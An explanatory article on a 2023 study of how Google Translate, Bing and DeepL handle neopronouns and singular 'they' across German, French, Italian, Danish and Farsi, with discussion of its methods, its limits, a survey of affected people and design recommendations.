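# How commercial machine translation handles neopronouns, as tested by Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues

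## Pronouns, grammatical gender and the problem for translation

In *What about "em"?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) tested how three commercial machine translation engines, Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL, handle English third-person pronouns. The test sentences used "he", "she", singular "they" and neopronouns, which are newly coined pronouns such as xe/xem. The engines generally did worse with pronouns other than "he" and "she". More of their output was ungrammatical or wrong in meaning, and they often translated neopronouns as gendered pronouns.

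The five authors come from computing and linguistics. Anne Lauscher, the first author, worked in the Data Science Group at the University of Hamburg, and Dirk Hovy worked in computing sciences at Bocconi University in Milan. Archie Crowley worked in linguistics at the University of South Carolina, and Ehm Miltersen at Aarhus University's School of Culture and Communication. Nozza, the second author, is an assistant professor at Bocconi in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. She mainly studies how to detect and counter hate speech and algorithmic bias on social media. In 2021 she co-wrote HONEST, which measures hurtful sentence completions by language models, and in 2022 she, Federico Bianchi, Lauscher and Hovy measured harmful completions about LGBTQIA+ people.

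### The English pronouns

English has two standard sets of gendered pronouns, he/him and she/her, as in "Olivia lost the game, so she was sad." A speaker may use singular "they" for one person because the person's gender is unknown ("Someone rang, but they left no message") or because it is that person's pronoun ("Liam received a good grade, so they were happy").

Neopronouns began as an alternative to "they". Lauscher and her co-authors call the sets that scholars have discussed for longer "traditional neopronouns" and chose "xe" and "ey" to represent them, as in "Liam received a good grade, so xe was happy."

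Nounself pronouns are derived from a noun, usually one related to how the person sees themself. The test used vam/vamp, as in "Liam received a good grade, so vam was happy." In *Nounself pronouns*, Miltersen (2016) dated the first example to late 2013 on the blogging platform Tumblr and studied the practice through 134 questionnaire responses from Tumblr users. Some people who use these pronouns are otherkin, meaning they do not identify as entirely human. Emojiself pronouns replace the pronoun with an emoji ("Liam received a good grade, so 🌸 was happy") and are meant for writing. Numberself pronouns use a number, as in "Liam received a good grade, so 0 was happy."

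Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, catalogued all of these, along with people who use several sets, switch between sets or want no pronoun at all. They also searched about 127 million lines of Reddit threads from 2010 to 2021 for words ending in "-self" or "-selves". "Themself" appeared 24,697 times and "xemself" 24 times, while most of the other matches, such as "peachself", appeared once. Many matches were not pronouns, but the search also caught only one form of each set, so the results give a rough idea of how rare these words are, not how many people use them.

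Every English set has five forms, and the sentences that Lauscher and colleagues wrote for their test show where each one goes:

| Form | Role in the sentence | Word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | subject | xe | Olivia lost the game, so xe was sad. |
| Accusative | object | xem | I like Olivia, so I met xem today. |
| Dependent possessive | before a noun | xyr | Olivia found xyr ring. |
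| Independent possessive | in place of a noun | xyrs | I had no phone, so Olivia gave me xyrs. |
| Reflexive | refers back to the subject | xemself | Olivia wanted to impress, so xe baked a cake xemself. |

"He" and "she" each have four distinct forms, because "his" and "her" each serve two grammatical functions. "Xe" has five, all of them rare, and software that handles "xe" correctly may still fail on "xyrs".

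### What the target language has to offer

A translator putting "xe was sad" into German could use "er" (he) or "sie" (she), but either one assigns a gender that the English did not. Copying "xe" keeps the person's own word, but German readers may not recognise it, and the English set has too few forms for German grammar, which separates an accusative ("ihn") from a dative ("ihm") where English uses "xem" for both. Repeating the name avoids gender but loses the pronoun. German speakers have coined neopronouns of their own but have not settled on one. Because each option has a drawback, Lauscher and colleagues did not count copying or omission as an error in itself.

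The size of the problem depends on grammatical gender, which sorts nouns into classes such as masculine and feminine and requires related words to agree with them. The study paired English with five languages that differ a good deal in grammatical gender.

| Language | Noun genders | "He" and "she" | Can the subject pronoun drop? | Neutral singular pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | none | he, she | no | they |
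| German | masculine, feminine, neuter | er, sie | no | none settled |
| French | masculine, feminine | il, elle | no | iel, disputed |
| Italian | masculine, feminine | lui, lei | yes | none settled |
| Danish | common, neuter | han, hun | no | hen, singular de |
| Farsi | none | u for both | yes | u |

Danish is unusual among the four gendered languages because its adjectives don't show whether they describe a man or a woman, though its pronouns still do. Rathje, a senior researcher at the Danish Language Council, explains in *Kønnet og kønsneutralt sprog* (2026) that the old masculine and feminine merged into a single common gender, probably between about 1350 and 1650. Samtalegrammatik, a grammar of spoken Danish at Aarhus University, distinguishes "den" and "det", which follow the grammatical gender of a noun, from "han", "hun", "hen" and "de", which speakers typically use for people.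 A Danish translator who finds a suitable pronoun has therefore solved most of the problem.

In French and Italian, adjectives and many participles, as well as pronouns, agree in gender with the person they refer to. Italian is a pro-drop language, meaning that speakers can leave out the subject pronoun because the verb ending usually makes it clear ("vado" already means "I go"). "Xe was sad" can therefore become "era triste", which has no pronoun and shows no gender, since "triste" has one form for everyone. But in "Xe was tired", the adjective has to be the masculine "stanco" or the feminine "stanca", so the translation is gendered even without a pronoun.

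Possessives behave differently again. "Olivia found xyr ring" is easy to translate into French ("sa bague") and Italian ("il suo anello"), because the possessive agrees with the ring and doesn't show the owner's gender. In German, the choice between "seinen" and "ihren" depends on the owner's gender. The same pronoun set can therefore be translated correctly in one sentence and incorrectly in the next, so it makes sense to test all five forms.

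Farsi has neither grammatical gender nor separate words for "he" and "she", so "she", "they" and "xe" can all become "u". This removes the risk of giving someone the wrong gender, but a reader of the Farsi cannot tell that the English used an unusual pronoun.

### How established the neutral pronouns are

A translation engine can hardly output a neutral pronoun if speakers of the target language have not agreed on one. The extent of agreement varies between languages and has changed since the test.

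French has "iel", a contraction of "il" and "elle" that refers to a person of any gender. The dictionary publisher Le Robert added it to its online dictionary in autumn 2021, and critics accused the dictionary of "wokeism" (Joly, 2021, *French dictionary accused of 'wokeism' over gender-neutral pronoun 'iel'*). The publisher's head, Charles Bimbenet, replied in a letter, reproduced in Language Log's post *iel* (2021), that a dictionary observes how the language changes and that including a word does not mean endorsing the ideas behind it. *De polémique linguistique à débat sociétal* (Carrier and Chicoine, 2022) follows the dispute through the French and Quebec press. The word entered the printed *Petit Robert* in spring 2022. Quebec's language office advised against using it. Carrier and Chicoine also record a complaint that matters for translation. The journalist Michel Feltin-Palas pointed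 out that the online entry gave no rule for agreement, so a writer who looked up "iel" still did not know which form of an adjective to use with it.

The French Senate has been less receptive to "iel" than Le Robert. In October 2023 a Senate committee widened a bill against inclusive writing to cover new pronouns such as "iel", according to the Senate's summary of *la proposition de loi visant à interdire l'usage de l'écriture inclusive* (2023). The Senate passed the bill, and the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à protéger la langue française* (2023) records that it reached the lower house on 31 October. A vote in one chamber does not make the bill law, but it shows that a word can be in the dictionary and still be far from official acceptance.

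Danish has gone furthest in accepting gender-neutral pronouns. Speakers borrowed "hen" from Swedish, where it was modelled on the Finnish "hän", and translated the English singular "they" as "de", otherwise a plural pronoun. In a Language Council survey of about 4,000 Danes, which Rathje summarises, half never used a neutral pronoun, 31% preferred "hen" and 20% preferred "de". Respondents who wanted a non-binary pronoun for themselves leaned towards "de". The council added both to its dictionary of new words in June 2025. It was the first Danish dictionary to include them, so none listed "hen" as a pronoun when Lauscher and colleagues ran their test. The dictionary also specifies that adjectives stay singular with singular "de", as in "De var træt" ("They were tired"), whereas Le Robert's online entry left agreement open. A larger general dictionary, Den Danske Ordbog, followed in June 2026.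 Its *Han, hun og hen* (2026) stresses that using the words is voluntary, and defends singular "de" by comparison with English, where dictionaries trace "they" for one person of unspecified gender back to 1450.

German and Italian had no neutral pronoun with institutional recognition in 2023. Rathje's article still describes the question as open for German in 2026. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Come rivolgersi ad un non "binario"?* (2021) quotes the 2021 position of the Accademia della Crusca, Italy's language academy, that Italian has no neutral pronoun and that "loro" (they) cannot function like singular "they", partly because agreement is much more important in Italian than in English. Some Italians write a schwa (ə) or an asterisk in place of the masculine or feminine ending. *L’Accademia della Crusca e il linguaggio di genere* (2023) explains why the academy recommends neither.

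### Misgendering and erasure

A bad choice of translation can misgender a person or erase their identity. Misgendering means referring to someone, accidentally or deliberately, with words for a gender that is not theirs. If "xe" becomes "er" in German and the person is not a man, the translation has misgendered them. Erasure is a broader term, which Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, use for anything that invalidates or obscures non-binary identities. In translation, it means losing the identity that a pronoun expressed. This can happen even when the translation doesn't assign a wrong gender, because an engine may drop the pronoun or turn it into something that no longer works as one. A translation can therefore avoid misgendering and still erase an identity, as the Farsi "u" and the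 Italian "era triste" both do with "xe", though many readers would find them perfectly good translations.

A person's pronouns do not reliably show their gender. Dev and colleagues point out that some non-binary people use "he" or "she", and that not everyone who uses "they" is non-binary. An engine that turns "xe" into "he" has probably misgendered someone, but nobody can be certain from the sentence alone.

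The same paper is the main source for the view that these errors are especially harmful in MT. Its survey had 19 respondents, all non-binary and familiar with AI. They tried public demonstrations of NLP tools for finding names in text, working out which words refer to the same person, and translation, then described harms that might result. For each task, more than 84% could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people, and respondents rated the harms as most severe in translation.

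Some of their examples concern what researchers call representational harm, which is about how a group appears in language. An engine translating from a language with one pronoun for everyone may produce "She is a nurse" because of a stereotype. Others concern allocational harm, in which someone loses a service or an opportunity. A non-binary patient who could be pregnant might not be asked about pregnancy before getting a new medicine, because a translated record used masculine words. A person might also be refused a visa because of machine-translated evidence.

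Respondents foresaw these harms or had encountered them, but the survey does not measure how often they happen. All but two respondents were white, most lived in the United States, and only one used xe/xem. Dev and colleagues treated the sample mainly as a trial of their questionnaire. It supports the fairly modest conclusion that people with reason to care, and some technical knowledge, judged translation the worst of three tasks.

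Dev and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model widely used at the time. They gave it a sentence containing a possessive pronoun and hid the matching subject pronoun in the next one, so that a sentence with "his" called for "he". BERT ranked the right word first 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she", 52% for "they" and 0% for "xe" and "ze". The zeros overstate the contrast, because BERT had only one slot to fill and neither word was a single unit in its vocabulary. That limitation doesn't explain the result for "they", which shows that a model could get a person's pronoun wrong even when the previous sentence indicated the right one.

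According to Lauscher and colleagues, most earlier research on gender bias in machine translation treated gender as binary. The best-known test set, which Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues published in 2019, checks whether engines translate developers as men and secretaries as women. Among the exceptions, Won Ik Cho and colleagues measured in 2019 whether neutral Korean pronouns stayed neutral in English, though they did not test neopronouns, and Danielle Saunders and colleagues tried a non-binary tag for word endings in 2020. Nobody had yet studied how machine translation handles neopronouns such as "xe" and "vam", or emoji used as pronouns.

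## The test of Google Translate, Bing and DeepL

Lauscher and colleagues took 20 English templates with a gap for the pronoun and filled the gap from eight pronoun sets, so that only the pronoun changed. They ran the resulting sentences through the three engines, and native speakers of the target languages judged the translations. The team presented the work in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto.

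### The sentences

Ten of the templates come from WinoMT, a test set for gender bias in translation. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built it by joining two earlier collections, Winogender and WinoBias. It has 3,888 invented sentences about people in different occupations and roles, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." Here "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation needs "la doctora", and "el doctor" would be an error that matches the stereotype of doctors as men.

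WinoMT scores translations automatically. One program matches each English noun to its translation, and another identifies the gender from the word's ending or article. In 2019, Google Translate got the gender right in 64% of the French sentences, 59% of the German and 40% of the Italian. Microsoft's engine scored 45%, 74% and 40% for the same languages. All four commercial engines in that study did better when the roles fitted the stereotype, as with a female nurse. Engines were therefore already making many mistakes with "he" and "she", so the gendered pronouns in the 2023 test are an imperfect baseline.

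Researchers still use WinoMT. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), for example, ran it on three openly available translation models. But WinoMT's scoring method could not evaluate neopronouns, because it checks the gender of the noun and ignores how the pronoun is translated. Only 240 of its sentences use a neutral pronoun, and that pronoun is always "they". Lauscher and her co-authors could use the sentences, but they needed people to judge the translations.

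Sentences that mention two people are also hard for software, whatever the pronoun. In *How Conservative are Language Models?*, Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022) gave the Winogender sentences to a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. It found the right person 44% of the time for "he", 43% for "she", 28% for "they" and never for "xe". The pronoun may therefore be only part of the reason an engine mistranslates a WinoMT sentence.

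The other ten templates are simpler. Each has a person named Olivia or Liam and a short plot, as in "Olivia lost the game, so xe was sad". Together they cover all five forms of a pronoun set.

The eight sets were "he", "she", singular "they", the traditional neopronouns "xe" and "ey", the nounself set "vam", one emojiself set and the numberself set "0". Combining them with the templates produced 164 English sentences, slightly more than one per combination. The target languages were Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian. DeepL did not offer Farsi, which left 14 pairs of engine and language and a total of 2,296 translations. Each pronoun set accounts for only about 20 sentences per pair, or about 290 translations in all.

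### What the annotators judged

The annotators compared each translation with the English and answered three questions about it:

- Is the translation grammatical?
- Does it keep the meaning of the English? They answered this twice, once ignoring the pronoun and once including it.
- Did the engine omit the pronoun, copy it unchanged or translate it?

If the output contained a pronoun of the target language, the analysis also covered whether that pronoun was gendered.

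One of the German outputs shows why a single score for "correct" would not have been enough. An engine translated "them", referring to one person, as "ihm", the dative form of "er" (he), which can also mean "it". A German sentence with "ihm" can be grammatical and otherwise accurate, so it may pass on grammar and on meaning when the pronoun is ignored. It fails only when the annotator includes the pronoun, because the German turns a person of unspecified gender into a man, a change that someone reading only the German can't detect.

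In the second, stranger output, one engine translated "eir ring", where "eir" is the possessive of "ey", as "Eir-Ring". German often joins two nouns into a compound, sometimes with a hyphen, so a German reader will take this for a kind of ring called an "Eir". The letters of the pronoun are still there, but they no longer show whose ring it is, so the translation erases the pronoun without misgendering anyone. It also lacks the article or possessive that a German noun phrase like this one normally needs.

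The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the judgements were. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two annotators reached 0.73 for German and 0.69 for Italian. For Farsi, one annotator labelled the same material twice and reached 0.86, but this measures only that person's consistency, and a second Farsi speaker might have judged differently. Social scientists often treat 0.8 as the threshold for reliable data and draw only tentative conclusions from scores between about 0.67 and 0.8, where the German and Italian scores fall. Agreement at this level is good enough for the larger gaps between pronouns or engines, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

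### Grammar and meaning

Translations were generally worse when the English pronoun was not "he" or "she". The share that were grammatical fell by up to 16 percentage points. The share that preserved the meaning fell by up to 13 points when the pronoun was ignored and by up to 47 when it was counted.

The 47-point drop is the least surprising, because German, French and Italian have no settled neutral pronoun for an engine to use. The two smaller drops are harder to excuse, because a translator who doesn't know the word "xe" can still get the rest of "I like Olivia, so I met xem today" right and write a grammatical sentence around the unknown word. The engines sometimes couldn't do this when they met an unfamiliar pronoun, and they mistranslated unrelated words, much as "eir" turned an ordinary ring into an "Eir-Ring".

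Only half of the Italian translations of sentences with singular "they" were grammatical, even though "they" is one of the most common words in English. Italian words must agree in number as well as gender, so an engine that treats "they" as plural has to use plural forms throughout the clause, and one that treats it as singular has to choose a gender. An engine could easily mix the two approaches in the same sentence.

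The share of Farsi translations that kept the meaning fell from 79% for gendered pronouns to 45% for the nounself set. Farsi has one pronoun for everyone, which ought to make neopronouns easiest to translate there, so the lack of a suitable word can't explain the fall. Most likely the engines did not recognise "vam" as a pronoun. The 45% is based on only about 40 translations, since there was one nounself set and no DeepL output, but a few odd sentences are unlikely to account for a fall of 34 points.

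### Copying, translating and assigning a gender

The engines translated "they" 90% of the time, about as often as the gendered pronouns "he" and "she" (89%), so the problem with "they" was the choice of translation. The engines usually copied neopronouns unchanged. They did this with the numberself pronoun in 74% of cases, the emojiself pronoun in 68% and the traditional neopronouns in about 58%.

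DeepL translated pronouns most often and Google copied them most often. Copying counted as neither a success nor an error, so this difference doesn't make one engine better than the other. A Google user was more likely to get a German sentence with "xe" left in it, while a DeepL user was more likely to get one that looked like ordinary German but might have assigned the person a gender. Which is preferable depends on what people with such pronouns want, which the team asked about in a separate survey.

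When the engines produced a pronoun in the target language, it was often gendered. "They" stayed neutral in 65% of the cases counted. Of the traditional neopronouns that the engines translated, 56% became gendered, as did the emojiself pronoun in 73% of its translations.

It would be easy to read the last number as meaning that the engines turned nearly three quarters of emoji into "he" or "she". They did not. The 73% covers only outputs that contained an existing singular pronoun, and most emoji never got that far. Out of 100 sentences with an emojiself pronoun, the engines copied the emoji in 68. That leaves at most 32 in which an existing pronoun could have appeared, and 73% of 32 is about 23. The same calculation works for "xe" and "ey":

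| | Emojiself | "xe" and "ey" |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 68% | about 58% |
| Not copied | 32% | about 42% |
| Gendered, as a share of the outputs counted | 73% | 56% |
| Gendered, as a share of all outputs, at most | about 23% | about 24% |

The last row is not from the paper. It is the product of the two rows above it, which assumes that the published percentages cover the same set of translations. It is also an upper limit, because some of the pronouns that the engines didn't copy were missing from the output or had turned into something else. By this estimate, the difference between emoji and traditional neopronouns mostly disappears. The engines may have assigned a gender about equally often to both, and the emoji figure may look worse mainly because the engines copied more of the emoji. The sample is also small, since 32% of some 290 translations is only about 90.

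The 65% for "they" also needs careful interpretation, because a neutral translation isn't always a good one. German "sie" with a plural verb and Italian "loro" both hide gender, but they refer to several people instead of one. And an engine can produce a neutral "sa bague" (their ring) in French without having handled "they" correctly.

### From Danish into English

Lauscher and colleagues also ran a smaller test in the other direction, with 48 Danish sentences. The engines translated the neutral pronoun "hen" as "he" in about 72% of cases and never as "they".

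The engines never translated the Danish "hen" as "they", which may be the clearest failure in the study. English offers "they" as an obvious translation, whereas German has no good word for "xe". The engines also translated "they" readily enough when it was in the English source, so the fault must lie in how they handled the Danish word.

Part of the difficulty may be that "hen" is also a much older Danish adverb of direction. Hovmark, who studies Danish dialects, describes such adverbs as linking a verb to a place or person, as in "løb hen til naboen" ("ran over to the neighbour"). An engine that parsed "hen" as an adverb might drop the pronoun or garble the sentence. That would not explain translations with "he", so it can account for at most some of the remaining 28%. "Hen" also looks like a misspelling of "han" (he), and the results do not show whether an engine wrote "he" because it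 corrected the spelling or because it treated the person as a man.

Other Danish neutral pronouns might well have produced different results. Singular "de" is spelled like the Danish word for "they", so an engine could translate it correctly even if it treated the word as plural. Brandl and colleagues found a similar contrast in a Danish language model. Perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 21% when they replaced "han" or "hun" with singular "de", and more than tripled when they used "høn", another new Danish pronoun. They had translated their sentences from a Swedish eye-tracking study, in which people took no longer to read "hen" than gendered pronouns.

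### Limits of the test

The test covers very few of the pronouns that people use. It includes only one set each of nounself, emojiself and numberself pronouns. The nounself set is "vam", which is not an English word, so an engine can do little except copy it or guess. A set built on an ordinary noun such as "peach" might give quite different results, because the engine could translate the noun literally and produce a German sentence in which a peach, rather than a person, was happy.

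The names are another weakness of the test. Most English speakers take Olivia for a woman and Liam for a man, and an engine that turns "they" into "er" in a sentence about Liam may be relying on the name. Saunders and Olsen (2023) argue in *Gender, names and other mysteries* that names are a poor guide to gender. "Andrea" is a man's name in some countries and a woman's in others, and some non-binary people choose a name because it has no gendered associations. An engine that relies on the name is therefore still making a mistake, but a different one from mishandling the pronoun. A version of the test with names like Taylor would have helped to separate the two mistakes.

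Some of the sentences with "they" are ambiguous. If the doctor asks the nurse "to help them in the operation", "them" could be the doctor or the whole surgical team. Even in "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", "they" could be Liam's parents. A plural translation is therefore reasonable. The plural is also the more likely reading on past evidence, since Saunders and Olsen found that "they" was overwhelmingly plural in large collections of film subtitles and European Parliament debates. Swapping the pronoun is also not always enough to make a sentence grammatical. According to *WinoPron* (2024), which revised the Winogender sentences, 17% of them need a different verb form with singular "they", because "he was" has to become "they were". *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025), a later English–French dataset, avoids some of these problems by pairing each English sentence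 with a French reference translation that shows whether "they" is one person. If it is, a plural translation is clearly an error.

A single annotator per language also scored most of the translations. Comparing languages is therefore risky, because a strict Italian annotator and a lenient Danish one would produce a gap that has nothing to do with the engines. Comparing pronouns within one language is safer, because the same person's habits affect both scores.

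A smaller doubt is that the researchers reached Google's engine through the translation function in Google Sheets, the company's spreadsheet program, and visitors to the Google Translate website may have seen different output. This matters most for the finding that Google copied pronouns more than Bing and DeepL did. All the scores also date from before the paper appeared in May 2023, and companies change these products without notice.

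Finally, every test item was a single sentence, whereas people often translate whole emails or articles. Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the engines failed even on short texts in languages with plenty of training data. If an engine can't translate "Olivia found eir ring" into German, there is little reason to expect better from a long document or a language with far less data. Most translation systems of the time also worked through a text one sentence at a time, as Saunders and Olsen note, so testing single sentences was not very artificial. Lauscher and colleagues' reply is convincing for "xe" and "ey", whose meaning in these sentences is clear to anyone who knows the words. It is weaker for "they", because a longer text could have shown whether the writer meant one person or several.

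## What affected people wanted and the case for identity-inclusive technology

The annotators could judge whether a translation misgendered someone, but not what the person described would have preferred. Lauscher and colleagues therefore surveyed affected people, most of them non-binary, about how an engine should handle their pronouns.

### The survey

The questions about translation came at the end of a questionnaire that first covered participants' identity, native languages and pronouns, and their views on how software should treat pronouns in general. The researchers recruited through international networks such as Queer in AI and a linguists' committee on LGBTQ+ issues, and through local groups such as Transgender Network Switzerland. Participants were unpaid and could skip any question.

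A pre-study between March and May 2022 tested the survey design with 149 people. The main phase, from 18 June to 1 August, drew 44 people. The preprint of the 2023 paper gives 49 in its introduction but 44 in its survey section. Lauscher and colleagues also give 44 in their 2022 conference paper, which used the same questionnaire. Participants were aged 14 to 43, mostly in their twenties, and their native languages included German, English, Danish, Persian and Russian.

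The survey offered four ways to handle a pronoun. For "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", they could look like this in German:

| Option | Possible German translation |
|---|---|
| Avoid the pronoun | Liam bekam eine gute Note, also war Liam glücklich. |
| Copy it | Liam bekam eine gute Note, also war they glücklich. |
| Translate it to a matching pronoun | Liam bekam eine gute Note, also war dey glücklich. |
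| List several | Liam bekam eine gute Note, also war er/sie/dey glücklich. |

Translating to a matching pronoun was the most popular option, but there was no consensus.

It is also the hardest option for an engine. Kalamazoo College's *A guide for language learners* cites a 2021 survey in which the most popular non-binary pronouns in German were "dey", "hen", "em", "sier" and "en". Even an engine that always used "dey" would need a rule for inflecting it. FAU, the university of Erlangen and Nuremberg, lists three patterns, so "I met them today" could be translated with "demm", "dem" or "dey". If Liam uses "hen" in German, "dey" would avoid gendering Liam but would still be the wrong pronoun.

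Forty-four people are too few to rank the options reliably. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Members of Queer in AI or a linguists' committee probably know more neopronouns than most non-binary people do, and may be keener to see them translated. A bigger survey could still have this bias. Gender Census (2022), a community survey of people who don't fit neatly into "man" or "woman", collected 39,765 usable responses the same summer, but it also relied on volunteers who heard about it through social media or word of mouth.

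The lack of consensus is a more reliable finding than the order of preference, because a few dozen people are enough to show that no single option suits everyone. But some of the disagreement may reflect the participants' languages. Farsi speakers already use "u" for everyone, so they have little reason to want a list of alternatives, while German speakers might well want one.

### Settings, flags and defaults

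Lauscher and her co-authors recommended that developers treat pronouns as an open word class, one that accepts new members freely, as nouns do. They also recommended offering personal settings for how to translate pronouns where possible, and otherwise avoiding translations that are likely to misgender someone, such as "er" for "xe". Personal settings make sense given the survey, since any fixed rule would have disappointed many of the participants.

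In Bocconi University's *How to Make Language Technologies More Inclusive*, Hovy says that translation systems pick a default. One alternative, which he admits "sounds extreme", is to leave the pronoun untranslated. He prefers a system that highlights pronouns that don't fit its training and prompts readers to choose.

This would probably have helped with the Danish "hen", where a reader could have picked "they" from a short list. But an engine can only flag a word it recognises as a possible pronoun. The engine that produced "Eir-Ring" seems to have treated "eir" as part of a noun, so it might not have flagged it.

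Nozza has since taken up personalisation on a larger scale, winning a €1.5 million Starting Grant from the European Research Council in 2023 for work on "personalized and subjective approaches" to NLP. The project is motivated by a similar doubt about whether one output can suit every user, though it is not specifically about pronouns.

### The five principles

The reasoning behind the recommendations comes mostly from *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, by Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy. They set out five desiderata, or requirements, for software that handles pronouns. Survey participants rated each from 1 ("I don't agree") to 5 ("I absolutely agree"). The ratings below come from the 39 participants left after the researchers excluded those under 18.

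| | Requirement | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Don't assume a person's identity or pronouns, for example from a name | 4.38 | 92% |
| D2 | Handle existing pronouns, including neopronouns | 4.62 | 92% |
| D3 | Accept new pronouns at any time | 4.38 | 85% |
| D4 | Allow several sets, and sets that alternate or change | 4.46 | 90% |
| D5 | Let people define their own pronouns | 4.62 | 92% |

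These high ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Lauscher and colleagues had already published the five requirements in a February 2022 draft, basing them on their own experience and informal feedback. The survey then asked people from sympathetic networks whether they agreed. It's easy to agree with a principle when doing so requires nothing further, and the same participants agreed far less when they had to choose an actual translation.

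Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy then compared four ways of building software against the five requirements.

Classic statistical modelling learns each pronoun from the texts it appears in, so it represents rare pronouns badly. Bucketing sorts pronouns into a few fixed groups, such as male, female and "other". A new pronoun can go into "other", but the software still makes assumptions about identity, and the smaller group tends to get worse results.

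Delexicalisation replaces every pronoun with the same neutral label, so the model can't learn that "John" usually goes with "he". The last approach, which the 2022 paper calls post-hoc injection, adds information about a person's pronouns later, through extra training or simple replacement when the software is running. It is modelled on the advice in LGBTQIA+ conversation guides to start with a generic pronoun such as "they" and switch once the person has told you theirs.

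| Approach | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic modelling | no | no | no | no | no |
| Bucketing | no | yes | yes | unclear | no |
| Delexicalisation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Post-hoc injection | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table records the researchers' reasoning. They did not build and compare four systems, so the perfect score for post-hoc injection shows what it could do in principle.

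### The cost of hiding pronouns

The researchers measured how delexicalisation affects coreference resolution, the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. One objection to delexicalisation is that software needs the difference between "he" and "she" to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They used OntoNotes 5.0, a standard collection of English news, conversations and web text, and replaced nearly 99,000 pronouns with one label for personal pronouns and another for possessives.

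The original system scored 80.6 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed links and false ones. When the researchers replaced the pronouns only in the test texts, the score fell by 21.2 points to 59.4, which shows how much the system had relied on the words themselves. When they also replaced the pronouns in the training texts, it scored 76.4, 4.2 points below the original.

The 4.2-point drop may overstate how much the method reduces performance, because the researchers also hid "I" and "you" unnecessarily, and the labels were new to the underlying language model. But software has to recognise "vam" as a pronoun before it can treat it like any other, and the experiment didn't test this because OntoNotes already marks which words are pronouns. The translation engines seem to have failed at this step.

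A coreference system only has to link "xe" to Olivia, whereas a translation engine has to write a word in the other language. If the engine hides every English pronoun behind one label, it also loses the "she" it needs to choose "stanca" over "stanco" in Italian. Delexicalisation could still help translation if the engine stored the original pronoun and used it to fill the gap afterwards, which would be a form of post-hoc injection.

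### Rare pronouns and developers' effort

Developers have limited time, and neopronouns are rare. In the Reddit search, "themself" was about a thousand times as common as "xemself". Many of the threads containing nounself pronouns were about the pronouns themselves, so everyday use may be even rarer.

Callaway (2022), in *From Ey to Ze*, also found that singular "they" was by far the most common choice in a survey of pronoun use among non-binary people. *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect*, a December 2025 brief from the Trevor Project, an American charity for LGBTQ young people, reports that 15% of transgender and non-binary young people used "they/them" and another 26% used combinations such as "she/they". Among those who used some other pronoun, the most common were "it/its" and variations of "xi/xe" and "zi/ze". The 2023 test did not include "it/its", which might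 be especially hard to translate because an engine will usually interpret "it" as referring to a thing.

A developer who can fix only one problem should start with singular "they", but the case for stopping there is weaker. The Reddit search returned 9,075 different words, most of them only once, and no list could keep up with the real pronouns among them. Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy argue for this reason that software should accept pronouns it has never seen. A general method for recognising an unfamiliar word as a pronoun and preserving it would work for "xe", "vam" and pronouns that nobody has coined yet. Rarity is a good reason not to add neopronouns one at a time, but a weaker reason to reject a method that covers them all. It is harder to say how much such a method would lower a commercial engine's performance, because the 4.2 points come from a different task.

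Rarity is also a poor measure of how much an error matters. If one sentence in a thousand contains a neopronoun, an engine can get all of those sentences wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time, but the errors all affect the same few people. These people often face the same problem elsewhere. In the Trevor Project's brief, only 46% of transgender and non-binary young people said that a lot, most or all of the people in their lives respected their pronouns.

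Neopronouns may also stay rare partly because people seldom see them. *A thematic analysis of attitudes towards English nonbinary pronouns* (Hekanaho, 2022), which drew on an online survey of 1,128 people, found more acceptance of non-binary "they" than of "ze" and "xe". But *Learning new neopronouns or task adaptation?* (2025) reports that participants rated neopronouns as more acceptable when they saw them later in a survey, after some exposure, though they may simply have got used to the task. If exposure does help, engines that replace "xe" with "er" make neopronouns less familiar by removing them from texts. Hovy similarly worries that widely used translation systems normalise the way of speaking that dominates their training data.

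### Choosing for someone else

Letting people define their own pronouns works well for a chatbot that talks to the person concerned, but less well for translation, because third-person pronouns usually refer to someone other than the user. If a German reader translates an English article about Liam, the reader's settings won't include the German pronoun Liam uses. Hovy's proposal to let the reader choose has the same weakness, because the reader may not know which pronoun to choose, and Liam may never have needed a German one.

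Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy take a partial answer from conversation guides, which advise using something generic until the person has said otherwise. The third recommendation of the 2023 paper leads to much the same default. In many cases, though, the person has said otherwise, because the English text already contains "xe". An engine that then falls back on neutral wording discards the best information available. It would be better to keep "xe", or to use neutral wording and show the reader which pronoun was in the original.

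Lardelli and Gromann (2023), in *Gender-Fair Post-Editing*, argue that the number of competing strategies makes it extremely hard to remove gender bias from translation engines, and they look at having people correct the output instead. Six professional translators each edited three English–German machine translations, using a different gender-fair approach for each. Post-editing lets someone decide who understands the options and can sometimes ask the person being described, but it doesn't help a person who pastes an email into a free translation website.

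### Neutral wording or visible neopronouns

Gender-neutral translation avoids marking a person's gender, for example by repeating a name or rephrasing. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023), a study of English–Italian translation, argues for it where gender is ambiguous or irrelevant. This is common in ordinary text. For example, "Someone rang, but they left no message" doesn't specify the caller's gender identity, so a neutral translation loses nothing.

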